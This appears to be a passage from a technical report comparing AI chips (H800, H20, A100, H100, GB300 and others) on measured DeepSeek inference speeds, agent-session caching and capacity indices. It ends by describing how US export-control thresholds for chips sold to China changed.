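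Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the speeds per server. The repost gives them for "each H800", which would make every chip eight times as fast. The day's totals confirm that the speeds are per server. At 14,800 tokens per second, writing 168 billion tokens in a day takes 131.4 servers. At 73,700 tokens per second, reading 608 billion takes 95.5. The sum is 226.9 servers, almost exactly the reported average of 226.75.

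An H800 assigned to decode therefore generated about 1,850 tokens per second. At 21 tokens per second for each session, it served about 88 sessions at once. The input figure overstates how fast the chips processed input, because 56.3% of the input tokens were already in KV caches that DeepSeek keeps on disk. Each chip processed the remaining tokens at about 4,000 per second.

### DeepSeek models on H20s

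The Chinese payments company Ant Group runs H20 clusters at very large scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, describe how it serves DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design and size as DeepSeek-V3. Single servers with eight 96 GB H20s handle prefill in the tensor layout, and groups of 16 chips handle decode in the expert layout. With inputs of 4,096 tokens, a prefill server read 16,500 tokens per second, or about 2,060 per chip. For decode, with outputs of 1,536 tokens, the results depend on how long the operator lets a session wait for each token:

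| Longest wait per token | Sessions per chip | Tokens/s per session | Tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 12 | 35 | 423 |
| 50 ms | 32 | 21 | 675 |
| 70 ms | 48 | 15 | 714 |

The middle row closely matches DeepSeek's service. The model design is the same, each session gets 21 tokens per second, and the average context is just under 5,000 tokens. Under these conditions, an H800 generated 1,850 tokens per second and an H20 generated 675, so 1,000 H20s matched the output of about 365 H800s. The ratio is rough because the H800 figure is a daily average from a live service, while the H20 figure comes from a benchmark run seven months later with newer software.

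Slowing each session from 50 to 70 ms per token allows 50% more sessions but raises total output by only 6%. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts the usual target for interactive services at 50 to 100 ms per token. Research agents have no human reader waiting, so their operator could drop that target, but doing so would add almost no output on an H20 running this model.

Arithmetic speed seems to be a large part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues used longer drafts in speculative decoding, output rose from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one session per chip but fell from 675 to 554 with 32, because the chip no longer had idle arithmetic units for rejected drafts. The team also rewrote the attention step to run in 8 bits instead of 16, which made the step about 70% faster and raised total output by 16.9% at 56 sessions per chip.

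LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports newer tests on a much larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights. Ant Group engineers and developers of SGLang, the open-source serving program behind both deployments, ran decode on the 141 GB version of the H20. A group of 16 chips generated 760 tokens per second per chip with 32 sessions of 4,000 tokens on each. With 16 sessions per chip, output was 584 tokens per second at 4,000 tokens of context and 519 at 128,000, a loss of only 11%. A group of 32 chips could hold four sessions of a million tokens per chip, at 177 tokens per second.

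Much of that performance came from software. On the same 32 chips, with 32 short sessions each, successive versions raised output from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip. With million-token sessions, the first version could hold one session per chip and wrote 27 tokens per second, less than a sixth of the final version's rate. One change was to store the expert weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, as IFP recommends for older chips. The final system scored 95.5% on a test of 1,000 school mathematics problems, just above the 95% the team required. LMSYS gives no score for the unmodified model on that test, so the loss of quality, if any, is unknown.

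Speculative decoding made the largest difference to the speed of a single session. Sixteen chips generated 38 or 39 tokens per second without it and 148 to 174 with an optimized version. A single eight-chip server was faster, at 183 to 271 tokens per second, because its chips exchange results only over the fast internal links, but it could hold only one million-token session.

Li, Liu and Lan (2026) show in *GC-MoE* where arithmetic begins to limit the H20. They timed one expert layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight H20s, using software that reserves a few of each chip's cores for communication. This software ran the layer 19% faster on average than the design they compared it with. The layer took 115 microseconds with one token per chip and 675 microseconds with 256 tokens per chip, less than six times as long.

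The paper's estimates suggest that arithmetic limits speed at 256 tokens per chip, although the paper attributes the time to reading weights. Dividing its arithmetic rate by its memory traffic gives 15 operations per byte at 32 tokens per chip, 60 at 128 and 120 at 256. The H20's ridge point, above which arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth is the limit, is 74. Between 32 and 256 tokens, memory traffic falls from 59% to 33% of the standard H20's rated bandwidth, while the arithmetic rate climbs to 54% of the peak. Eight B300s ran the layer about twice as fast at one token per chip, in line with their bandwidth, and four times as fast at 256, which also fits an arithmetic limit on the H20. These times are for one layer, so they don't convert directly into tokens per second for a whole model.

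### What the reduced links cost

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains how DeepSeek designed its model and software around the H800's reduced links between chips in the same server. These links carry 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek's software achieves about 160. Traffic between servers goes through network cards, one per chip, each rated at 50 GB/s and achieving about 40 in practice. The model uses both the links and the cards heavily because it sends every token to eight experts, which may be on eight different servers.

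DeepSeek's remedy is to divide the model's 256 experts into eight groups of 32, put each group on its own server, and limit the router to four groups per token. A token crosses the network once for each server it is sent to, and the server's internal links carry it to the right chips, so it makes at most four network transfers instead of eight. The limit applies from training onward, so a laboratory that runs someone else's model can't add it later without changing how the model behaves.

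Training required more changes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism, which would have put heavy traffic on the links between chips in each server. Its software scheduled communication to overlap fully with computation, but Zhao and colleagues report that moving the data occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 cores. For inference, the network cards move the data without using those cores. The software also splits each batch in two, so that the chips can process one half while transferring data for the other.

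Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast a session could run if communication were the only limit. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and sends each token to nine experts (eight chosen ones and one that every token uses). Every token consists of about 7,000 numbers, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds

With two half-batches and 61 layers, this comes to 14.8 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second. DeepSeek's users got less than a third of that speed. With links of 900 GB/s in each direction, as in a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second.

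The limit of 67 comes from the network cards between servers and has little to do with export rules, since H100s with the same cards would face it too. Comparing H800s with H100s running a similar model is a better test of the reduced links. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s, with inputs of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's H800 servers each produced 14,800 output tokens per second, a third less. But their sessions were longer, and by Liu's figures a token takes about 1.5 times as many operations with 5,000 tokens of context as with 2,000. That alone could account for the difference. The reduced links seem to have required a great deal of engineering from DeepSeek and slowed training somewhat, but they may have reduced inference output very little.

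The A800 has the same 400 GB/s links as the H800 but less than a third of its 16-bit arithmetic speed. Its calculations take longer, so more of the communication can finish while they run, and the reduced link speed should matter less than on an H800.

On Ant Group's H20 systems, the constraint is the network between servers. The chips kept the full 900 GB/s within a server, but each server has four network cards, compared with eight in DeepSeek's H800 servers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the decode groups small. With 16 chips, about half of the expert traffic stays inside a server, and with 32 chips only a quarter does. At 32 sessions per chip, the smaller group generated 675 tokens per second per chip and the larger one 585. At eight sessions per chip, the larger group was slightly faster, at 293 compared with 278, because each chip held fewer experts and had fewer weights to read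 from memory.

### What the A100 loses without 8-bit floating point

DeepSeek publishes R1's weights as 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 can store but can't calculate with, so the owner has to convert them. SGLang's documentation page *DeepSeek R1* lists the hardware for each option: 32 A100s or A800s for 16-bit weights, 16 for 8-bit integers, and eight A100s for 4-bit weights. The weights take up about 1,340 GB at 16 bits, 671 GB at 8 bits and 336 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight A100s has 640 GB of memory, slightly too little for the 8-bit weights. Eight H20s have 768 GB and can hold the published weights without conversion.

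The 16-bit option slows the A100 the most. Each weight takes up twice as much memory as at 8 bits, so the A100 reads weights as fast as a chip with 1.02 TB/s of bandwidth would read 8-bit weights. That is 30% of the H100's bandwidth, compared with 61% in the conversion by specifications. 8-bit integers avoid this loss and double the arithmetic speed, but someone has to convert the model and check that a few unusually large values don't spoil its output. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 saves memory but its arithmetic speed stays at 312 TFLOP/s, which is slightly faster than the H20 at 8 bits.

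Few measured speeds for large models on A100s are available. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2025) reports tests at ByteDance on 64 chips of the A100's generation. It identifies them only as 80 GB Ampere GPUs, but their 400 GB/s links match the A800. The models had 132 to 317 billion 16-bit weights, the median request had 571 input tokens and 159 output tokens, and each output token could take up to 150 ms. For the two smaller models, ByteDance's system generated up to 2.56 times as many tokens per chip as the open-source program vLLM and 1.28 times as many as Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. For the largest, which had to run across several servers, the factors were 7.11 and 1.90. The paper gives only these ratios, so an A100's speed in tokens per second can't be determined from them.

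*Human-Less LLM Serving* calculates a ceiling of about 145 tokens per second for one session of a small, 7-billion-weight model on an A100 at 16 bits. In Chen's tests of similar models, the A100 reached 19–42% of what its bandwidth allows. Together, these figures suggest roughly 30 to 60 tokens per second for one session, and far more in total when the chip serves a batch.

### Dividing the work among different chips

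All the large DeepSeek deployments above run prefill and decode on separate servers. The prefill server sends the finished KV cache over the network to a decode server. Even when all the chips are alike, this split keeps long prompts from interrupting sessions that are generating text, and it lets the operator choose a different layout for each phase. Engineers at vLLM call it especially useful in the expert layout, where a token on one chip may need an expert on any other and the chips must stay synchronized.

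For DeepSeek's models, sending the cache takes much less time than computing it. At 70 kilobytes per token, a session of 100,000 tokens has a 7 GB cache, which one network card can send in about 0.2 seconds at 40 GB/s. Eight H20s would need at least six seconds to compute it at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured. But Zhao and colleagues warn that fetching caches from a server's main memory can saturate the connection that the network cards also use, which delays the expert traffic.

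Splitting prefill and decode between chip types makes a mixed stock more valuable because each type can do the phase it suits better. Suppose an owner has 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H20s, and jobs on which an H20 spends equal time on prefill and decode. If prefill speed follows arithmetic and decode speed follows bandwidth, an A100 using 8-bit integers takes 0.47 times as long as an H20 for prefill and 1.96 times as long for decode. If every chip does both phases of its jobs, the stock completes about 910 jobs in the time an H20 takes to do one phase of one job. If the H20s only decode, while the A100s do all the prefill and use their remaining time to help with decode, the stock completes about 1,220, a third more. With 16-bit arithmetic on the A100s, the gain is about a fifth.

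LMSYS describes a mixed deployment of this kind for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 96 GB H20s handle prefill, since they don't have to keep caches for long, and the 141 GB H20s handle decode. Four prefill servers with 32 chips in total processed a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds.

Specifications don't always show which chip to use for prefill and which for decode. Based on its specifications, an H20 should be much slower than an H800 at prefill and about as fast at decode. In the measurements with DeepSeek's models, it had about half the H800's speed at prefill and only 36% at decode. DeepSeek's prefill servers may have kept spare capacity for busy hours, which would make the H800 look slower at prefill than it is. Still, an owner of both chips would have to test the model on them before using only H20s for decode.

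ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer goes further by splitting the decode phase itself, running each layer's attention on one group of chips and its experts on another. Attention needs memory for caches, while the experts can use a lot of computing power if they receive enough tokens. Each expert gets only a fraction of a batch, so the system collects tokens from several attention groups to keep the experts' chips busy.

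One group would sit idle while the other worked, so the system cuts each batch into smaller ones and passes them back and forth. If T is the time each group needs per layer and C is the time to send the results across, the number of smaller batches has to be at least

2 × (1 + C ÷ T)

Keeping the chips busy requires splitting each batch of requests into three micro-batches when communication is fast and four when it is slower. In tests on A100-class chips, going from one micro-batch to two multiplied output by 1.9, and a third added another 10–38%.

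The two groups can also use different chips. At ByteDance's prices, H20s provide 2.8 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as L40S cards, which provide 4.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as H20s. Zhu and colleagues ran attention on H20s and the experts on L40S cards. This cluster generated up to 3.24 times as many tokens per dollar as vLLM running on H20s alone.

It is unclear how much of that gain comes from mixing the chips, because there is no comparison with MegaScale-Infer on H20s alone. The gain was at most 1.86 times against TensorRT-LLM on H20s, but ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer already beat TensorRT-LLM by 1.28 to 1.90 times when both ran on identical A100-class chips. An owner would also need software that can manage a mixed cluster, which neither vLLM nor TensorRT-LLM could do in the versions that Zhu and colleagues tested.

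### Measured speeds and predicted speeds

The table counts output tokens on decode chips only. The last column divides the speed by the chip's memory bandwidth in TB/s, so chips limited only by memory bandwidth would score about the same on the same work.

| Chip and source | Model | Chips per group | Context | Tokens/s per session | Tokens/s per chip | Per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | – | about 5,000 | 20–22 | 1,850 | 552 |
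| H100, LMSYS | DeepSeek | 96, with prefill | 2,000 input | – | 2,790 | 832 |
| H200, vLLM | DeepSeek | – | – | – | 2,200 | 458 |
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | R1 | 16 | about 5,000 | 35 | 423 | 106 |
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | R1 | 16 | about 5,000 | 21 | 675 | 169 |
| H20, Zhang and colleagues | R1 | 16 | about 5,000 | 15 | 714 | 179 |
| H20 (141 GB), LMSYS | V4-Pro | 16 | 4,000 | 24 | 760 | 158 |
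| H20 (141 GB), LMSYS | V4-Pro | 16 | 128,000 | 32 | 519 | 108 |
| H20 (141 GB), LMSYS | V4-Pro | 32 | 1,000,000 | 44 | 177 | 37 |

Only the H800 row and the H20 row at 21 tokens per second are similar enough to compare directly. The H100 figure comes from shorter inputs, and V4-Pro is a much larger model. The A100 is missing because ByteDance published only ratios.

For the matched pair, 1,000 H20s should equal 1,190 H800s based on memory bandwidth, but only 150 based on 8-bit arithmetic speed. StepFun's cost comparison for very large batches implies 170. The measured value was about 365, which is closer to the arithmetic prediction than to the bandwidth prediction.

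Judging the H20 by its memory bandwidth overrates it here, because most of that bandwidth goes unused. Zhang and colleagues report that each session gains 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per step, so a step with 32 sessions takes about 88 ms. An H20 could read 350 GB in that time, but by Liu's figures it needs to read only about 70 GB, most of it weights. Arithmetic limits this model more than bandwidth does. This is consistent with the finding in *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* that DeepSeek's form of attention does over a hundred times as many operations per byte as the original form.

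Comparing peak arithmetic speeds underrates the H20 because the H800 used a smaller share of its peak. By Liu's figures, generating a token at 5,000 tokens of context takes about 165 billion operations. At that rate, each H20 sustained about 110 TFLOP/s, or 37% of its peak, and each H800 about 305 TFLOP/s, or 15%. Communication, uneven demand for experts and the changing traffic of a live service probably account for much of the H800's shortfall. The H20 loses less to such delays because it can do less arithmetic in the same time.

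Liu's estimates agree fairly well with measurements. Scaled to 40 sessions per chip, the estimates range from 425 to 912 tokens per second per chip, and Zhang and colleagues measured 675 with 32 sessions and 714 with 48. The agreement is partly coincidental, because Zhang and colleagues used shorter sessions than Liu, a network twice as fast, and speculative decoding.

StepFun's estimates suggest that H20s do better with models that group their attention heads, but this is harder to check. The closest evidence is Meng and Pan's test of the attention step alone, in which the 141 GB H20 beat the H800 after they changed the form of DeepSeek's attention. ByteDance's models also group their heads, but its results include no H800s.

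Memory capacity can matter more than arithmetic speed or bandwidth when sessions must be fast. For sessions with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens that must each receive 50 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982. These rates appear to count input and output tokens together, so they don't belong in the table. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and only 43% more bandwidth, yet its throughput was about 13 times as high. With no speed target, it was about twice as high.

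The likely cause is that eight H200s can hold the whole model in one server, while eight H100s can't and must exchange results over the slower network at every layer. An H800 has the same 80 GB as an H100, so it has the same problem. An H20 server can hold the model, though with less space left for caches than an H200 server. For a few fast sessions, an H20 may therefore be worth considerably more than the third of an H800 it was worth in large batches.

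## Long agent sessions and the comparison with the newest chips

Most speed measurements on H800s and H20s come from sessions of a few thousand tokens, but coding agents work with much longer ones. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's first dataset came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, or about 320 input tokens for each output token.

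Nearly all of that input repeats earlier turns of the same session, so more than 95% of it can come from the KV cache. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the theoretical median at 99.2%, which a server can reach only if it never discards a cache it will need again.

In the replay described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the load on a system is the number of live session trees. In each tree, a main conversation can start several child conversations, wait for them and then resume. The prompt text is synthetic, but the lengths, the pauses between turns and the overlap between prompts come from the recordings. Every replayed conversation starts with a unique marker, so a server can reuse a cache within a session but not from an earlier replay of the same recording.

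SemiAnalysis's benchmarks include the A100, H100 and H200, but not the H20, the H800 or any Huawei chip. At launch, AgentX covered only one Hopper chip, the H200. The effect of long sessions on the export-compliant chips therefore has to be calculated.

### What caching saves and what it costs

The table gives a rough estimate of the saving by applying speeds measured with DeepSeek's models to AgentX's median request. An H20 read about 2,060 new tokens per second and wrote 675, while an H800 read about 4,000 and wrote 1,850. Times are in chip-seconds (one chip working for one second).

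| Input already in cache | New tokens to read | H20 prefill | H20 decode | H800 prefill | H800 decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142,000 | 69 | 0.66 | 36 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 7,100 | 3.4 | 0.66 | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| 99.2% | 1,136 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Longer contexts slow both phases, so the real times would be higher. Still, at the highest cache rate, an H20 does the job in about 1.2 chip-seconds instead of 70. With 95% of the input cached, prefill on an H20 still takes five times as long as generating the output, and even at 99.2% it takes almost half the total time. The H20 does 43–51% as much work as an H800 in all three cases, so on these measurements caching makes both chips faster without favouring the H20.

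The saving requires extra memory. In DeepSeek-V3's compressed format, a 142,000-token session needs a cache of about 10 GB. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the roofline model misses the limit set by memory capacity, because a chip whose memory is full may use little of either its arithmetic speed or its bandwidth.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which eight B300s served DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 512 active coding sessions for eight hours. The caches didn't fit in the chips' own memory, and when they were stored only there, 60% of the prefill work went into recomputing text that the server had already processed. Adding shared flash storage for caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. The share of successful requests that got a first token within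 five seconds rose from 44% to 97%.

Those B300s ran out of memory despite having about three times as much as an H20, so owners of older chips have even more reason to add storage. Fetching a cache from fast enough storage, like sending one between servers, is many times faster than recomputing it.

Storage should help research agents more than the benchmarks suggest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays agent sessions for a similar benchmark, and its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* reports that tool calls in those sessions take up to five seconds, with a median of about one. But a research agent may wait hours for a training run. If a thousand waiting agents had 10 GB of cache each, the caches would fill 10 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary flash drives, and would take up no chip memory until the results came in.

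Newer models also need less memory per token. A million-token session would take up 70 GB in DeepSeek-V3's format, but each of Ant Group's 141 GB H20s held four sessions of that length with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that measures chips by how much agent work they can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the reason, which is that inference performance can improve by much more than arithmetic speed.

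The index keeps the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300s instead of H100s. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 in the index, on the agent workloads that Epoch models. A conventional stock estimate compares chips by 8-bit arithmetic, by which a GB300 equals 2.5 H100s. A thousand H100s therefore count as about 400 GB300s in a conventional estimate and about 40 in the index.

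Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. The index gives a chip in a GB300 NVL72, the 72-chip rack, about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an ordinary eight-chip server, although the two chips have the same design. If the chip in the rack is worth 25 H100s, the B300 in the server would still be worth about 13.

No single specification accounts for a factor of 13. The GB300 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory. But all the extra memory is free for caches, which allows much larger batches that make better use of both the bandwidth and the arithmetic. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* gives an example from late 2024. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 GB at 16 bits, and eight H100s have 640 GB, so their operator has to compress the model or split it across servers. In a test of the model, eight of AMD's MI300X chips generated about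 1,970 tokens per second and eight H100s generated 643, because the H100s had no memory left for a larger batch.

How much the rack helps depends on the model and how fast the model must run. Wing VC, citing SemiAnalysis, gives 941 tokens per second for a B200 in an eight-chip server and 4,130 for the same chip in a 72-chip rack. This 4.4-fold difference is more than twice what the index implies for the B300.

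### What faster growth means for old stocks

Li combines the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, counting all chips sold to date. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li expects the pace to slow.

Chips in use at the start of the year supplied at most 38% of the world's 8-bit computing power at the end of the year (1 ÷ 2.6), and at most 22% of its capacity to run agents (1 ÷ 4.6). These limits follow from the two growth rates and assume that all the older chips were still running. In that case, for each unit of capacity at the start, new chips added 1.6 units of arithmetic and 3.6 units of agent capacity, so they could run 2.25 times as many agents per FLOP/s as the older chips (3.6 ÷ 1.6).

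Memory seems to explain much of this. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch estimate that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown 4.1-fold a year, which is closer to the growth in agent capacity than to the growth in arithmetic capacity.

A 22% share is an average for all chips sold before mid-2025, including early Blackwell chips, so the share held by Hopper chips and A100s must be lower. In a fleet where H100s and GB300s each supply half of the 8-bit arithmetic, the H100s would provide only about 9% of the agent capacity, because a GB300 has ten times as much capacity per FLOP/s as an H100 on the index.

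This makes older chips less useful only relative to newer ones. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s can run at least as many agents as it could a year earlier, and more if its software has improved. But it has fallen behind competitors that bought the new racks, by more than the difference in FLOP/s would suggest.

### A measured gap between Hopper and a rack

The index is a model, so a measurement on real systems is a useful check. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays coding sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. It finds the largest number of agents a system can serve at once within set limits on output speed and on the wait for the first token, then divides that number by the power the system draws.

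Forkast reports that a GB300 NVL72 served 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second per agent, roughly 20 times as many as the H200. A GB300 is rated at twice the power of an H200, so it probably served closer to 40 times as many agents per chip. That makes the rack's lead larger than in Epoch's index, even though an H200 has more memory and bandwidth than an H100.

The chips can't account for all of that gap. AMD's MI355X has about as much memory and memory bandwidth as a GB300, yet an eight-chip server supported only 3,551 agents per megawatt, fewer than the H200. Artificial Analysis built the MI355X configuration itself, without a submission from AMD. The rack's fast links and better-tuned software probably explain the difference.

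Better software alone can make a chip perform as well as the next generation. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimization system, Maxwell, tripled the peak output of B200s running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with the open-source program vLLM. On AgentX, the optimized B200s beat every comparable published GB300 result. Wing VC mentions a 19-fold gain on one AMD chip from software alone.

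How much this helps old chips depends on who does the tuning. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 contributions to open-source serving programs that developers tuned with AgentX. Much of that work should carry over to other chips, but developers test it on the chips in the benchmark, which don't include the H20. H20 owners therefore have to do more of the tuning themselves. Ant Group's engineers did this and more than doubled the output of their H20s.

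Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports Nvidia's own measurements of its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, on recorded coding sessions. Per megawatt, the rack produced up to 30 times as much output as a GB300 NVL72. The 30-fold gain occurred at the most favourable operating point, so the typical gain is smaller.

### The H20 against the H100 and the GB300

Epoch AI's *AI chip production* converts chips by FLOP/s in its January 2026 sales data. An H200 therefore counts the same as an H100, and an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, which is too low for most decode work. The index suggests that FLOP/s also greatly overstates the value of an H100 relative to a GB300. So an H20 could be worth more than its FLOP/s ratio implies when compared with an H100, but less when compared with a GB300.

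Both can be true only within limits. One GB300 equals 17 H20s in 8-bit FLOP/s and 25 H100s on the index. The two measures agree if an H20 is worth 25 ÷ 17, or about 1.5, H100s. FLOP/s overvalues the H20 relative to the rack if the H20 is worth less than that, and undervalues it there too if it is worth more. For the A100, the two measures would agree at 3.1 H100s. The A100 isn't close to that on any measure, so FLOP/s certainly overvalues it relative to the rack.

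Liu's formulas from the section on specifications can show whether the H20 falls above or below 1.5. The next table applies them to a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8-bit weights, in the expert layout. The assumptions are that each session has 142,000 tokens, active sessions fill the chips' memory, the chips run at their rated speeds, and all network delays overlap with other work. With sparse attention, the chips read a quarter of each cache per step, the same reduction as in Liu's results.

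| System | Sessions held | Tokens/s per chip, full attention | Tokens/s per chip, sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 A100s | 11 | 38 | 44 |
| 16 H100s | 11 | 62 | 72 |
| 16 H20s | 37 | 113 | 178 |
| 16 H200s | 109 | 260 | 440 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 1,710 | 720 | 2,200 |

Dividing the rack's output per chip by the others' gives the number of older chips that one GB300 replaces:

| Chip | Full attention | Sparse attention | By 8-bit arithmetic |
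|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19 | 50 | 8 |
| H100 | 12 | 30 | 2.5 |
| H20 | 6.4 | 12 | 17 |
| H200 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

For the H100, the result is 12 to 30, a range that includes the index's 25. This is because an H100 in a 16-chip group has only about 7 GB of memory left for caches after the weights and overhead. The group holds 11 sessions and spends most of each step reading weights for that small batch. In the rack, the experts are spread over 72 chips, so each chip has 237 GB for caches and room for 24 sessions. At a million tokens per session, the 16 H100s could hold one session and the 16 H20s could hold five.

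The H20 is worth 1.8 to 2.5 H100s here, above the break-even value of 1.5, so counting FLOP/s undervalues it even in a comparison with the rack. In the test of one expert layer described in the last section, eight B300s were only two to four times as fast as eight H20s, which supports the same conclusion.

Three things could reverse that result, starting with the size of the group. In groups of 64, each H100 holds fewer experts and has 38 GB left for caches, so by the same formulas a GB300 is worth 3.7 to 6.5 H100s. An H20 in such a group is worth 0.6 of an H100 with full attention, because its arithmetic speed limits it, and 1.2 with sparse attention. This calculation leaves out the extra traffic that larger groups send over the slow network between servers.

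Prefill is another. If a GB300 can do prefill in 4-bit arithmetic, which it runs three times as fast as 8-bit, matching it would take 51 H20s. Comparing the chips by 8-bit FLOP/s would then overstate the H20's relative prefill speed threefold. How much this matters depends on the cache rate.

Real systems also fall short of their bounds, perhaps by different factors. The formulas put one GB300 at 2.8 to 5 H200s, but Artificial Analysis's measurements imply about 40. If H20 systems fell as far short of their bounds as the H200 system did, one GB300 would replace 90 to 100 H20s, and counting H20s by FLOP/s would overvalue them more than fivefold. Well-tuned software could close much of that gap. Without a measurement of H20s on the same agent sessions, the H20's value relative to a rack remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

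Counting by FLOP/s overvalues both the H100 and the A100 relative to the rack in every version of the calculation, by a factor of about 1.5 to 12 for the H100 and 2.4 to 6 for the A100 in 16-chip groups. The H800 can't do better than the H100 because its links are slower. Sixteen Ascend 910Cs, with 128 GB of memory each, would have room for about 88 sessions, more than twice as many as 16 H20s, but the chip's software problems make any estimate of its speed doubtful.

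### A few very fast copies

The rack's advantage mostly disappears when the owner wants a handful of copies to run as fast as possible. Fast links among 72 chips don't help much with a single session. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that runs the whole decode phase as one continuous task on the chip instead of launching thousands of small ones. With an input of 8,000 tokens, TileRT ran the 744-billion-weight model GLM-5 at 340 tokens per second for a single session on eight B200s. The previous best was 181 tokens per second on a GB300 rack.

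At that speed, fixed delays take up more time than reading the weights. Memory bandwidth has doubled or tripled with each generation, but according to SemiAnalysis the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. That should favour older chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that each token from the same model requires reading 42 GB at 8 bits. If bandwidth were the only limit, eight H200s could generate about 910 tokens per second and eight H20s about 760, both well above the 340 that TileRT reached on newer chips. However, SemiAnalysis published no TileRT speeds for Hopper chips, and the program supports only a few models.

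Running copies this way takes many chips per copy. TileRT serves one session per eight-chip server. On a conventional system in the same article, raising each session's speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut output per chip from about 5,900 to 200. An owner of 8,000 older chips might therefore run 1,000 very fast agents or many thousands of slow ones. The disadvantage relative to an owner of new racks would be smallest with the fast agents.

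## What the export thresholds measure and what they miss

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security limits chip exports. Exporters need a licence for chips above the limits, and the bureau has usually reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial. The limits have covered arithmetic speed since October 2022. They didn't cover the memory bandwidth of finished chips until April 2025, and they still don't cover memory capacity. Running many automated AI researchers depends heavily on both memory bandwidth and capacity.

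### How the rules changed

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions, and its arithmetic score was at least 4,800. The score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB/s, so it only just meets both thresholds. The rule did not count connections to volatile memory as links, so it set no limit on how fast a chip could read that memory.

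A chip complied if it stayed under either of the two limits. The H800 scores 15,832, more than three times the arithmetic limit, but its dedicated links carry only 400 GB/s. Its connection to the server's main board adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s, which is under the 600 GB/s limit. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia was able to sell the H800 in China for nearly seven months.

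The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales with two new measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. Datasheets count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so TPP equals the datasheet speed times the bit length. Exporters must use the speed without sparsity, and the number format with the highest score counts. The die area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the performance density by adding a cheap die of an older type.

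The link test disappeared. One of the bureau's replies to public comments states that it kept the test, but the revised entry contains none, and the National Law Review (2023) lists it as removed. These are the thresholds for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Performance density | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, refusal presumed |
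| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notice to the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

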